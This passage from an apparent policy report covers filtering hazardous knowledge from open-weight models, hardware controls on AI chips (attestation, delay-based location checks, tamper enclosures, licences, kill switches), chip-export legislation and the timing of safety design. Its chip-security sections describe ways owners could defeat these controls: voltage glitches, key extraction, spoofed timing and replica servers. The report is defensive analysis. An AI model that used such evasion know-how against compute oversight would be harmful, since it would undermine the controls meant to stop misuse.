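Moonshot's approach avoids most of this cost because it repeats only the later stages, but the model keeps whatever it learned earlier. Developers can also try to make a finished model forget a subject, but so far fine-tuning has brought much of the knowledge back.

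Removing too much is easier to correct than removing too little, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The developer can supply the missing documents when somebody needs them, or train the model on them later. That training may take many steps, since a model that resists 10,000 steps of training by an attacker will also resist the developer's. But the developer has the removed documents and far more computing power than the attacker, and can release the improved model whenever it is ready.

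### What honest users lose

Much of the knowledge that filters remove has good uses. For example, a scientist designing a gene therapy needs to know which virus efficiently carries genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, and the biology test includes that question. The researchers acknowledge that the models might also have learned things from the removed documents that standard tests don't measure.

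Scientists can give the model the relevant papers to restore some of the removed knowledge. This works well for a question about one known paper, but less well when they want the model to suggest a connection nobody has pointed out to it.

Deleting every harmful document could also make a model harder to monitor. Sam and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could tell harmful text from safe text using a model's internal calculations. The classifier did better the earlier the model had encountered safety material, especially with the warning tags. Some monitors work in much the same way.

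In computer security, attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Moonshot's cuts make Kimi somewhat less useful for this work, while attackers can still download DeepSeek's model, which is better at hacking according to Moonshot's own figures.

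## Tamper protection in AI chips

Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a model of that size needs many specialised chips to run, and only a few companies design them. Several groups have therefore proposed building safeguards into the chips. A chip could prove which software it is running, report roughly where it is, or stop working without a valid licence. The licence requirement is much more controversial because the chip would enforce a rule by itself, whereas the other two safeguards only provide information to someone who would then have to act.

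Similar mechanisms are already common in other products. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions the checks that keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and the security modules that some online games use against cheats. AI chips are harder to protect because the likely attacker owns them. A company that has smuggled 1,000 chips can take a few apart in its own laboratory and use what it learns to tamper with the rest.

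### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* lets somebody far away check what software a chip is running. It works roughly like this:

1. The factory gives each chip a secret key, which never leaves the chip, and puts the matching public key in a register. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to forge them.
2. The person checking sends the chip a random number, so that the chip can't reuse an old answer.
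3. The chip computes a *measurement* of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. This is a short string of digits that comes out completely different if anyone changes even one character of the firmware.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with its secret key.
5. An attestation service checks the signature against the register and the measurement against a list of approved versions. If both match, it issues a certificate.

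The approved firmware can then sign for the programs that run on it, as Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* explains. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can already attest to their firmware, although *5G CATS* (2026) notes that this doesn't reveal where the chips are.

A valid certificate proves only what one chip ran. A company with 1,000 chips could prove that 900 of them ran weather simulations and leave out the other 100, which trained a forbidden model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting signed records until they account for the whole capacity of a data centre.

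An owner can also attack the chip physically. When a chip starts up, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how a brief, precisely timed voltage disturbance can make a poorly protected chip accept unsigned firmware. It is worse if the owner extracts the chip's secret key, because any computer can then use it to sign false measurements in the chip's name.

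### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A server in a known place, called a *landmark*, can send a chip a random number and time the signed reply. If the reply takes T milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip's distance d in kilometres has an upper limit:

d ≤ 300 × T / 2

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light covers only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, which lowers the practical limit to 1,000 km. If the routers and the chip take up 2 ms and the cables run 30% longer than a straight line, the chip is about 615 km away.

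Even the loosest limit is useful in some places. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms isn't on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only for chips that respond in under a millisecond. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) therefore recommend many landmarks near countries where smuggling is likely.

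A computer in Singapore can't impersonate a chip in Shanghai, because it doesn't have the chip's key. It can forward the landmark server's challenge to the chip, but the signal then needs at least 25 ms to reach Shanghai and return. A smuggler has a better chance of hiding a chip's location if the landmark's operator assumes ordinary internet speeds. If the operator treats a 10 ms round trip as a distance of 615 km, a chip on a private and unusually direct fibre line could be almost 1,000 km away. An attacker who breaks into the landmark can falsify the timing.

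Slow replies are harder to interpret because the chip may be in the wrong country, or in the right one with a bad connection. Since congestion can only add delay, the landmark can reduce false trips by sending many requests and keeping the fastest reply. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't reply, so the method misses smuggling before installation.

Still, it is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method could also catch a fraud that inspectors might miss, because a replica server can't sign a random number. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included filling a facility with non-working replica servers with the right serial-number stickers.

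### Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures

Attestation and location checks both depend on the secret key, so the chip needs physical protection. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels. They also cover matters such as passwords, but the physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components |
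| 2 | Tamper-evident seals or coatings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and secrets that disappear when somebody opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of a breach from any direction, immediate erasure of secrets, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, though an older IBM device had been broken, and Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures. AI chips are much harder to enclose than these devices. One Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant through without letting a probe in.

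A tamper-responding enclosure might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which a sensor detects, using a battery when the power is off. If the device guards cryptographic keys, erasing them is enough. But a chip smuggler mainly wants computing power, so the response may have to destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it or permanently changing thousands of tiny *antifuses* that it needs to work.

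A chip that destroys itself when tampered with deters attackers more than self-destructing model weights do, because a chip can't be replaced by downloading another copy. But false alarms are also more expensive. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips replaces 450 a year. If false alarms destroyed one chip in 10,000 each year, they would add only ten replacements. However, a cooling failure that overheated the whole building might trigger every tamper sensor at once.

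A tamper-evident enclosure needs no battery or destructive mechanism, and a false alarm leads only to an inspection. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt the seals and cameras used to monitor nuclear material and have a version ready within one to three years. Seals work against an owner who wants to cheat secretly, but not against a government that openly seizes a data centre and expels the inspectors.

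### What firmware can do and what needs new chips

CNAS proposed introducing these protections in stages. Manufacturers would start with a firmware update that makes exported chips require an *operating licence*, a cryptographic key that the owner has to renew. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, and later generations of chips would be tamper-proof enough to need fewer inspections. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to do the work, most of it on physical security.

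In the same month, the think tank RAND published a working paper by Kulp and colleagues on exempting chips with suitable safeguards from export controls. Petrie and colleagues link two of their own mechanisms to that paper. Under *offline licensing*, a chip needs a current licence but no internet connection. In a *fixed set*, chips can communicate at full speed only with each other, so a buyer can't combine many small purchases into one large cluster. Firmware can check a licence, while a fixed set works best with dedicated hardware that encrypts the traffic between chips.

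A firmware licence depends on the chip's existing security, which must stop the owner from going back to an older version without the licence check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that Nvidia's H100 has protection against this, but probably not enough, so secure licensing might need new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each of which would check the licence separately, so that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of checks instead of one.

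*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, or FlexHEG, is the most ambitious of these proposals. David Dalrymple proposed the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the 2025 reports on it. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a small *guarantee processor*, which could read the data and instructions going in and out. An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without ruining the device, and that the rules could be changed without new hardware.

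A rule might limit how much computation goes into training one model. To enforce it, the processors would have to keep a separate count for each chip, or they could count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would count its own operations twice and get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

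Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add such a system:

| Method | Works on existing chips? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | Proves what ran, but the owner can run something else |
| Firmware | Often, with the manufacturer's help | Weak against physical attacks |
| Added hardware, such as a new network card | Yes | Easier to detach or deceive |
| Hardware built into the chip | No | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

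The last figure combines the one to four years needed to change the leading designs with the 2.7 to 3.9 years needed for the new chips to replace the old ones in advanced AI development. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027, before companies finished building a huge number of data centres. By their estimate, only software, firmware or added hardware could have met that date.

Parts of the system exist. One FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, and other researchers have used attestation to test a model without revealing either the model or the test. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* names two groups working on tamper protection, Tamper Sec and Earendil, but says there is little public information about how secure their products are.

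Even a perfect FlexHEG chip couldn't assess how people use its results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, where the chip couldn't detect whether the user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### When the licence runs out

A regulator can disable a chip more reliably by refusing to renew the licence it needs to run than by sending it a signal to stop, because the owner can block the signal. The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect and how long an honest owner can keep using the chip when the licence server is unavailable.

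Suppose licences last 90 days and owners renew them every 30 days. The server can be down for 60 days before any owner's licence expires, but a thief who steals a chip just after a renewal can use it for 90 days. If licences last one day and owners renew them every hour, the thief can use the chip for at most a day, but owners' licences start to expire after a 23-hour outage.

When a licence does expire, the chip can stop, slow down or carry on.

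| Chip's response | Honest owner during an outage | Smuggler with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Loses every service that runs on the chips | Has no usable chips |
| Slows to a tenth of its speed | Keeps a few essential services, but large projects stall | Has the power of 1,000 chips |
| Carries on | Notices nothing | Never needs a licence |

A chip that stops working when it can't reach its licence server fails closed. The outage can hurt people who have nothing to do with the licence, such as hospital patients whose scans are read using the chips. If a cyberattack shut down the server, every chip that depended on it would eventually stop, much as Waymo's cars all waited for the same remote staff. A chip that keeps working without the server fails open. The hospital can still read scans, but a smuggler can avoid the licence check by unplugging a cable, and the harm falls on the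 people the export rule was meant to protect.

Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it seems a reasonable compromise, but the speed is hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne point out that a high minimum speed leaves the regulator with little control, while a very low one is almost the same as stopping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that allow a fixed number of operations instead of a fixed time. In an outage, the busiest owners would use up these licences first, and they might well include hospitals.

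Restricting what the chip does is probably better than restricting its speed. Petrie and colleagues suggest a *baseline ruleset* that always allows small clusters and specific approved programs. The hospital's scan reader would keep working at full speed, while nobody could train a large new model. But regulators couldn't withdraw these permissions, so if someone found a dangerous use for an approved model, or a bug in the baseline rules, owners could refuse the correction.

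### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia opposes building backdoors, kill switches or spyware into chips. It argued in 2025 that a hidden way into a chip, or a switch that disables it, gives hackers a target that the owner can't remove and makes foreign customers distrust American technology. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which a researcher soon found a serious flaw.

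CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporter's defence of the US bill on chip smuggling, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a manufacturer could apparently still add one voluntarily. The reply's main point is still right, because a chip that answers a timed request keeps working wherever it is.

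Nvidia's objection applies much more strongly to operating licences. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a licence for general use is effectively a remote off-switch, and that a worldwide system could be badly abused. They propose an open design that outsiders can inspect. The mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

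They also suggest dividing control among several governments. If a licence needs signatures from k of n governments, then n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. If three of five governments must sign, three have to refuse before a chip stops. If all five must sign, any one of them can stop it. If one signature is enough, each government can keep its own chips running even if all the others refuse. A country that worries about American control would prefer this last arrangement, but it is of little use for enforcing an agreement.

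Stealing the licence key would do less damage than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, because the thief could issue licences for smuggled chips but couldn't cancel anybody else's. To stop honest owners' chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licences expired or get malicious firmware onto the chips. Long licences and several independent servers would make blocking renewals much harder.

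### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would require exporters to verify that advanced AI chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill's original text gave the government 180 days to require location verification on the chips (quoted in TechRadar, *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*).

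The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this version allows a year, and that periodic inspections of the buyer's premises can replace technology in the chip. The Commerce Department would choose the method. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The objection is sensible, and the Super Micro case suggests that some owners would do more than that to deceive inspectors.

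The industry has given mixed messages about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

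Other evidence supports Foster. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic version of the delay check for the H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. Nvidia's version measures delays to the company's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald expect delay checks to take about a year to introduce. In 2025, before Nvidia confirmed its work, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years.

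Nvidia's software is optional and, according to *5G CATS*, only reports whether a chip is in an authorised region. An honest company can use it to prove its chips haven't moved, but a smuggler will leave it off. The software would catch smugglers only if the government kept a register of exported chips and investigated any that stopped reporting. *5G CATS* proposes a separate chip that would check the location using 5G signals and act on a violation by itself, which is the kind of enforcement Nvidia opposes.

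On 8 December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the House's annual defence bill now included the Chip Security Act. The Act was not yet law, but the article cited Bloomberg as saying that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

### Chips already sold

The committee's text applies to chips when somebody exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. On a plain reading, it does not cover a chip that is already in a foreign data centre and stays there.

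Engineers can add some protection to existing chips. If the owner agrees, they can put seals and cameras around the servers, replace a network card or install software that produces signed records. A check that estimates a chip's location from its response delay can use the secret key that recent chips already have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that governments could perhaps establish the location and owner of many existing chips retrospectively.

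Updates can't add anything that has to be part of the silicon, such as antifuses spread through the chip, thousands of separate security blocks, or a guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the circuits it monitors. They also can't supply the missing hardware if a chip has no secret key or is poorly protected against a return to old firmware.

Firmware updates also need the owner's cooperation. A new chip could refuse to run until its owner installs the latest version, but a chip sold without that rule will keep running the old one. Honest companies would install an update that added a licence check, at least if the law required it, but smugglers would not, so the update would mainly restrict the chips of least concern.

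If manufacturers began work on built-in protection in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that protected chips would replace unprotected ones in advanced AI development between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. Even then, chips too old to train the newest models could still run a downloaded model such as Kimi.

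## What engineering evidence and European law say about timing

How much protection to build in before release depends heavily on whether it can be added or changed later. A chipmaker can't add a guarantee processor to an AI chip that has left the factory, but Anthropic relaxed Claude Fable 5's biology filter two months after launch. Safety engineers mostly recommend building protection in early, with good reason. But the best-known figure supporting this advice, that a late fix can cost 100 times as much as an early one, rests on much weaker evidence than its popularity suggests.

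### The case for early design

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces them for a university course on computer security. One principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A program starts with no access, and somebody has to list everything it may do. The alternative is to allow everything except a list of forbidden actions.

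Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a designer's mistakes are easier to notice in a list of permissions than in a list of prohibitions. A program that lacks a permission it needs stops working, so somebody complains and the designer corrects the list. If a dangerous action is missing from a list of prohibitions, everything seems to work, and the gap may stay open until an attacker finds it.

The principle is much easier to apply at the start. A company that has let every program read its customer database for five years may no longer know which programs need that access. If it starts requiring permissions, it will find out when some of them, perhaps including the one that sends invoices, stop working.

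Leveson (2013) writes in *An Introduction to System Safety* that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety while they are still working out the concept, the requirements and the overall structure. At that stage they can often remove a hazard altogether. The designer of a chemical plant, for example, may be able to choose a process that uses no toxic gas. Once the plant is built, its owner can only add alarms and ventilation, which usually cost more and work less well.

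Leveson's history of the field begins with the Atlas F missile. The US Air Force had 71 of them, and four blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Each engineer had been responsible for the reliability of one component, but nobody had been responsible for how the components worked together. Problems in how components work together are hard to fix late because they aren't located in any single component.

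Leveson gives no source for the 70 to 90 percent figure. It also counts decisions, not accidents or money, so it doesn't show how many of those decisions engineers could later reverse at a reasonable cost.

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies the same approach to learned components. It recommends that designers identify the hazards first and then decide on a safeguard for each one. It also recommends giving every learned component its own *novelty detector*, a monitor that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data.

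Machine learning gives designers an extra reason to plan such a monitor early. Neural networks learn to represent only what they need for their training task. A network that learns to tell cars from lorries by their shape may ignore lights completely, so a detector that reads the network's internal calculations might miss a vehicle's flashing blue light. Adding the detector after training doesn't bring back information that the network never learned to keep. The experiments on filtering training data also support starting early, since the filtered models withstood fine-tuning that quickly undid protection added later.

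### The case for waiting

The National Academies' report also contains some of the best arguments for waiting. It acknowledges that some safety problems appear only when a system operates in the real world. Engineers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they have thought of, and before deployment they can't check whether those resemble the ones that will occur in use.

Fleming and Leveson (2018), in *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, argue that engineers should design safety in from the beginning, but they acknowledge that this is difficult. They say the main barrier is that existing tools for analysing hazards are weak at that stage, and they propose a new technique to overcome it.

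A designer who guesses wrong may build a safeguard that does harm. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* describes a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. When its controllers lost their internet connection, they restarted to restore it, which is a sensible response to a software fault. But attackers had flooded the connection with traffic, so it stayed down and the controllers kept restarting until the heating went off. Residents were cold for a week, until somebody disconnected the system by hand and put it behind a firewall.

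Massacci uses this case to question the principle of fail-safe defaults. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about computers that store information, where refusing someone access leaves them no worse off. But when software controls a machine, refusing a person control can be dangerous. Massacci's other example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots couldn't regain control from software acting on faulty sensor readings. A US government catalogue of security measures tells organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed but, as Massacci points out, doesn't explain how to choose.

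A good early design can also go out of date. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter from a book by Leveson, explains that accidents often follow changes to a system or its surroundings that break the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. Waymo's confirmation requests, for example, worked until the fleet outgrew the staff who answered them. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions where later engineers will find them, which takes little effort and is probably worth doing whatever else a company decides.

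Most systems never need most of the safeguards that could be built into them, and each one costs money to design and test and causes false trips for as long as it is in use. This is the last argument for waiting, but the decision also depends on how bad it would be to lack a safeguard when it is needed. Few houses ever need their smoke alarms, but people install them because an undetected fire can kill.

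### Where the 100-fold claim comes from

Many software engineers believe that early work pays for itself because mistakes become far more expensive to fix over time. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to the software engineer Barry Boehm. Boehm reported the effect in 1976, when programmers still used punch cards, and published the best-known version of the cost curve in his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. The data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, fixing a mistake in the requirements cost about 100 times as much by the time of delivery as it did at the start. The curve was much flatter on small projects, which people who repeat the claim tend to leave out.

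Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources with data from real projects, including Boehm's original four, and in many cases nobody can check the underlying figures. A 2004 report on NASA projects shows how the claim came to look better supported than it was. It listed nine sets of figures from what it called studies of the cost of errors, but only one set, Boehm's, came from real project data. Four were made-up examples, and another was a pen-and-paper exercise.

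Some evidence also counts against a steep rise in the effort needed for later fixes. At one NASA centre, fixing certain non-critical mistakes took an average of 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late. On a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took only about twice as much effort as changes to the code and tests. Boehm attributed this to the team's early work to remove risks from the system's structure.

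### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each mistake arose, when they removed it and how long each fix took. The table gives the median time per mistake in minutes. The first check was a review or inspection, and the later tests covered the assembled program.

| Where the mistake arose | First check | Integration test | System test |
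|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

If the 100-fold claim held for these projects, a requirements mistake that took 13 minutes to fix at the first check would have taken about 22 hours by the end. The largest median in the table is 33 minutes. The only increase in the study that passed the researchers' statistical tests was for mistakes made during planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes when developers first tested the code.

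The study is good evidence against a universal law, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless. Fix times for requirements mistakes roughly doubled, but they varied so much that the researchers couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. The typical project was small, with six people working for about two months. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method from the institute where two of the four authors worked. The authors disclose this and don't extend their findings to projects run in other ways.

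The study's data stop at delivery, which is the biggest gap for anyone planning a safe mode, because a retrofit to a car or a released model comes later. The study also treats all mistakes alike, though about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation, which are very different from giving a robotaxi somewhere safe to stop. For fixes after delivery, engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported costs 137 and 117 times those of early fixes on large projects, but they didn't publish the data.

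Menzies and colleagues make an exception for a system's basic structure. In their example of an aircraft carrier, a bad early decision about the ship may be too expensive to change, but engineers can keep revising the software for its lifts and radar displays. Their results are therefore compatible with Leveson's argument, which is mostly about structure, but undermine the idea that a developer should build every safeguard early because any later change will be ruinously expensive.

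### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation shows which facts matter most. Suppose building a safe mode now costs 1 unit, say €1 million, and there is a 20% chance that the system will need it. Adding it later would cost 3 units, and the delay would cause another unit of harm.

If the company waits, it pays nothing in four cases out of five and 4 units in the fifth, an average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units. Building the safe mode now costs 1 unit, so the company should wait, even though a retrofit costs three times as much. If the retrofit cost 100 units, as the famous claim suggests, waiting would cost an average of 20.2 units, and the company should build now. The decision therefore depends on the evidence about the cost of late changes.

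But a retrofit may also turn out to be impossible. Write p for the chance that the system needs the safe mode, r for the cost of the retrofit, d for the harm from delay, q for the chance that the retrofit fails, and L for the loss if it does. The average cost of waiting is then:

p × [(1 − q)(r + d) + qL]

Suppose the retrofit fails one time in ten, with a loss of 20 units. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20) = 1.12 units, so the company should build the safe mode now.

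| Chance that the retrofit fails | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Wait |
| 1 in 16 | 1.00 | No difference |
| 1 in 10 | 1.12 | Build now |
| 1 in 2 | 2.40 | Build now |
| Certain | 4.00 | Build now |

A company that hosts its own model is near the top of the table because it can change the surrounding software at any time. A company that releases a model's weights is at the bottom because it can't add anything to the copies other people have downloaded. The US Air Force added Auto GCAS to its F-16s forty years after their first flight, which shows that a retrofit can work well even when the delay has caused a great deal of harm.

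The case for building now is weaker if the designer may be guarding against the wrong thing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the early safe mode is useless and the company still faces the same average cost as if it had waited. Building now then costs 1 + 0.2 × 1.12 = 1.22 on average, more than the 1.12 for waiting. With these figures, an early safe mode is worth building only if the chance of a wrong guess is below about 11%.

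A low chance of needing the safe mode is a reason to wait, unless a failed retrofit would cause an enormous loss. If the chance falls from 20% to 2%, waiting costs only 0.11 units, and the loss would have to exceed 464 units for building now to be cheaper. A loss that large would be absurd for a tool that sorts holiday photographs, but not for a model that might help somebody start an epidemic.

The model adds up everyone's costs, but the company may not bear all of them. If the harm from delay and the loss from failure both fall on other people, the company's expected cost of waiting is at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. It will wait, even when building now would be better for society. This is a good argument for laws about timing.

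### Building only the attachment points

A company can build the parts of a safe mode that would be hard to add later and leave the rest until it knows more. Builders do something similar when they lay an empty pipe under a new road, so that somebody can later run a cable through it without digging up the road.

Suppose these attachment points cost 0.2 units, halve the price of a retrofit to 1.5, and reduce the chance that the retrofit fails from 10% to 2%. The average cost is then 0.2 + 0.2 × (0.98 × 2.5 + 0.02 × 20) = 0.77 units, compared with 1 for building everything now and 1.12 for waiting. If the system never needs the safe mode, the company loses 0.2 units instead of 1.

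For a hosted language model, the attachment point could be a place in the server software that every request and answer has to pass through. Once the developer knows what to block, it can add a classifier there. For a software agent, the attachment point could be a separate program that checks permissions, even if it allows almost everything at first. The F-16's digital flight controls provided such an attachment point unintentionally.

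The National Academies' report similarly recommends an "outer loop" for systems that will meet things their designers never saw. In this loop, the system detects a novelty, and the developer collects data on it and retrains the system. Designers can build the loop without knowing what the novelties will be.

A serious drawback of attachment points is that attackers can use them too. If a developer can add a restriction through an update, someone who takes over the update system may be able to remove one. Nvidia made much the same objection to kill switches in chips. An attachment point therefore needs tamper protection from the start, even before a safe mode exists.

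### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, education, credit and border control, and some safety components in products. The Act applies to any *provider* that puts such a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Deployers*, the organisations that use the system, also have duties. Three of the Act's articles include provisions on safe modes and tamper protection.

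| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Article 9(5) | Reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", then add mitigation and controls for those that remain |
| Article 14(3) | Identify measures for human oversight before sale. The provider builds them in "when technically feasible", leaves them for the deployer to carry out, or does some of each |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Let a person intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state |
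| Article 15 | Make the system resilient to faults, possibly with "backup or fail-safe plans", and to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter it |

Article 9(5) puts Leveson's order of priorities into law by requiring a provider to try to design a risk out before it relies on a filter or a warning. How much this demands depends largely on what "technically feasible" means. A company that never planned for a safe mode could argue that adding one to its finished product isn't feasible. Accepting this argument would reward the company for its neglect. The article refers to design *and development*, so the more natural reading is that the company has to ask what was feasible while it could still change the design.

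Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on sale, but doesn't always require the provider to build them into the product. The provider can leave some or all of the measures to the deployer, who might, for example, have a second employee check each decision.

Article 14(4)(e) comes closest to requiring a safe mode. It refers to a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system halt in a safe state. But a person has to notice the problem and press the button, and a system that makes a thousand decisions a minute could do a lot of damage before then. The article also applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", which allows exceptions for systems that would be dangerous to halt.

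Article 15 lists fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust but doesn't require them. Its protection against tampering covers only unauthorised third parties. That excludes a hospital that switches off a safeguard in its own software and, presumably, somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight model under a licence that permits it. The Act deals with such cases elsewhere, by treating anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider.

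Most of the systems in the earlier sections fall outside these provisions. The Act exempts military systems such as the X-62A. Claude and Kimi are general-purpose models, whose providers have separate duties, though a company that builds one into a hiring tool would have to meet the high-risk rules. The EU regulates cars and aircraft mainly through their own safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules, and to add requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the machinery rules.

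### When the duties begin

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, shortly before many of them were due to start. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products under EU safety law. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

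The delay happened mainly because companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The Act requires a safe state but doesn't specify how quickly a system must reach it or how an engineer should test it. European standards are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is legally presumed to comply. A voluntary standard such as IEEE 7009 may be useful to the company's engineers but doesn't by itself carry that presumption.

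Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the postponement was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties begin. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the same reason in its account of the May 2026 political deal. This implies that some necessary standards were still missing at that point. The new dates are fixed, so companies may have to comply even if the standards are late again.

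The EU put broad duties into law first and left the technical details to be added later. This was reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but the duties provide no protection until somebody finishes the details.

Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, unless it is meant for public authorities. This spares companies some expensive retrofits. But if adding a safe mode counts as a significant change, the rule could discourage companies from adding one, because doing so would bring the whole system under the Act.

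### California's shutdown bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began to train a large model, whereas the EU's deadline is the day a system goes on the market. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train.

A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all modified versions under the developer's control. The developer also had to write down in advance the conditions for a shutdown, protect the model against unauthorised access and unsafe modification, and review its plan every year.

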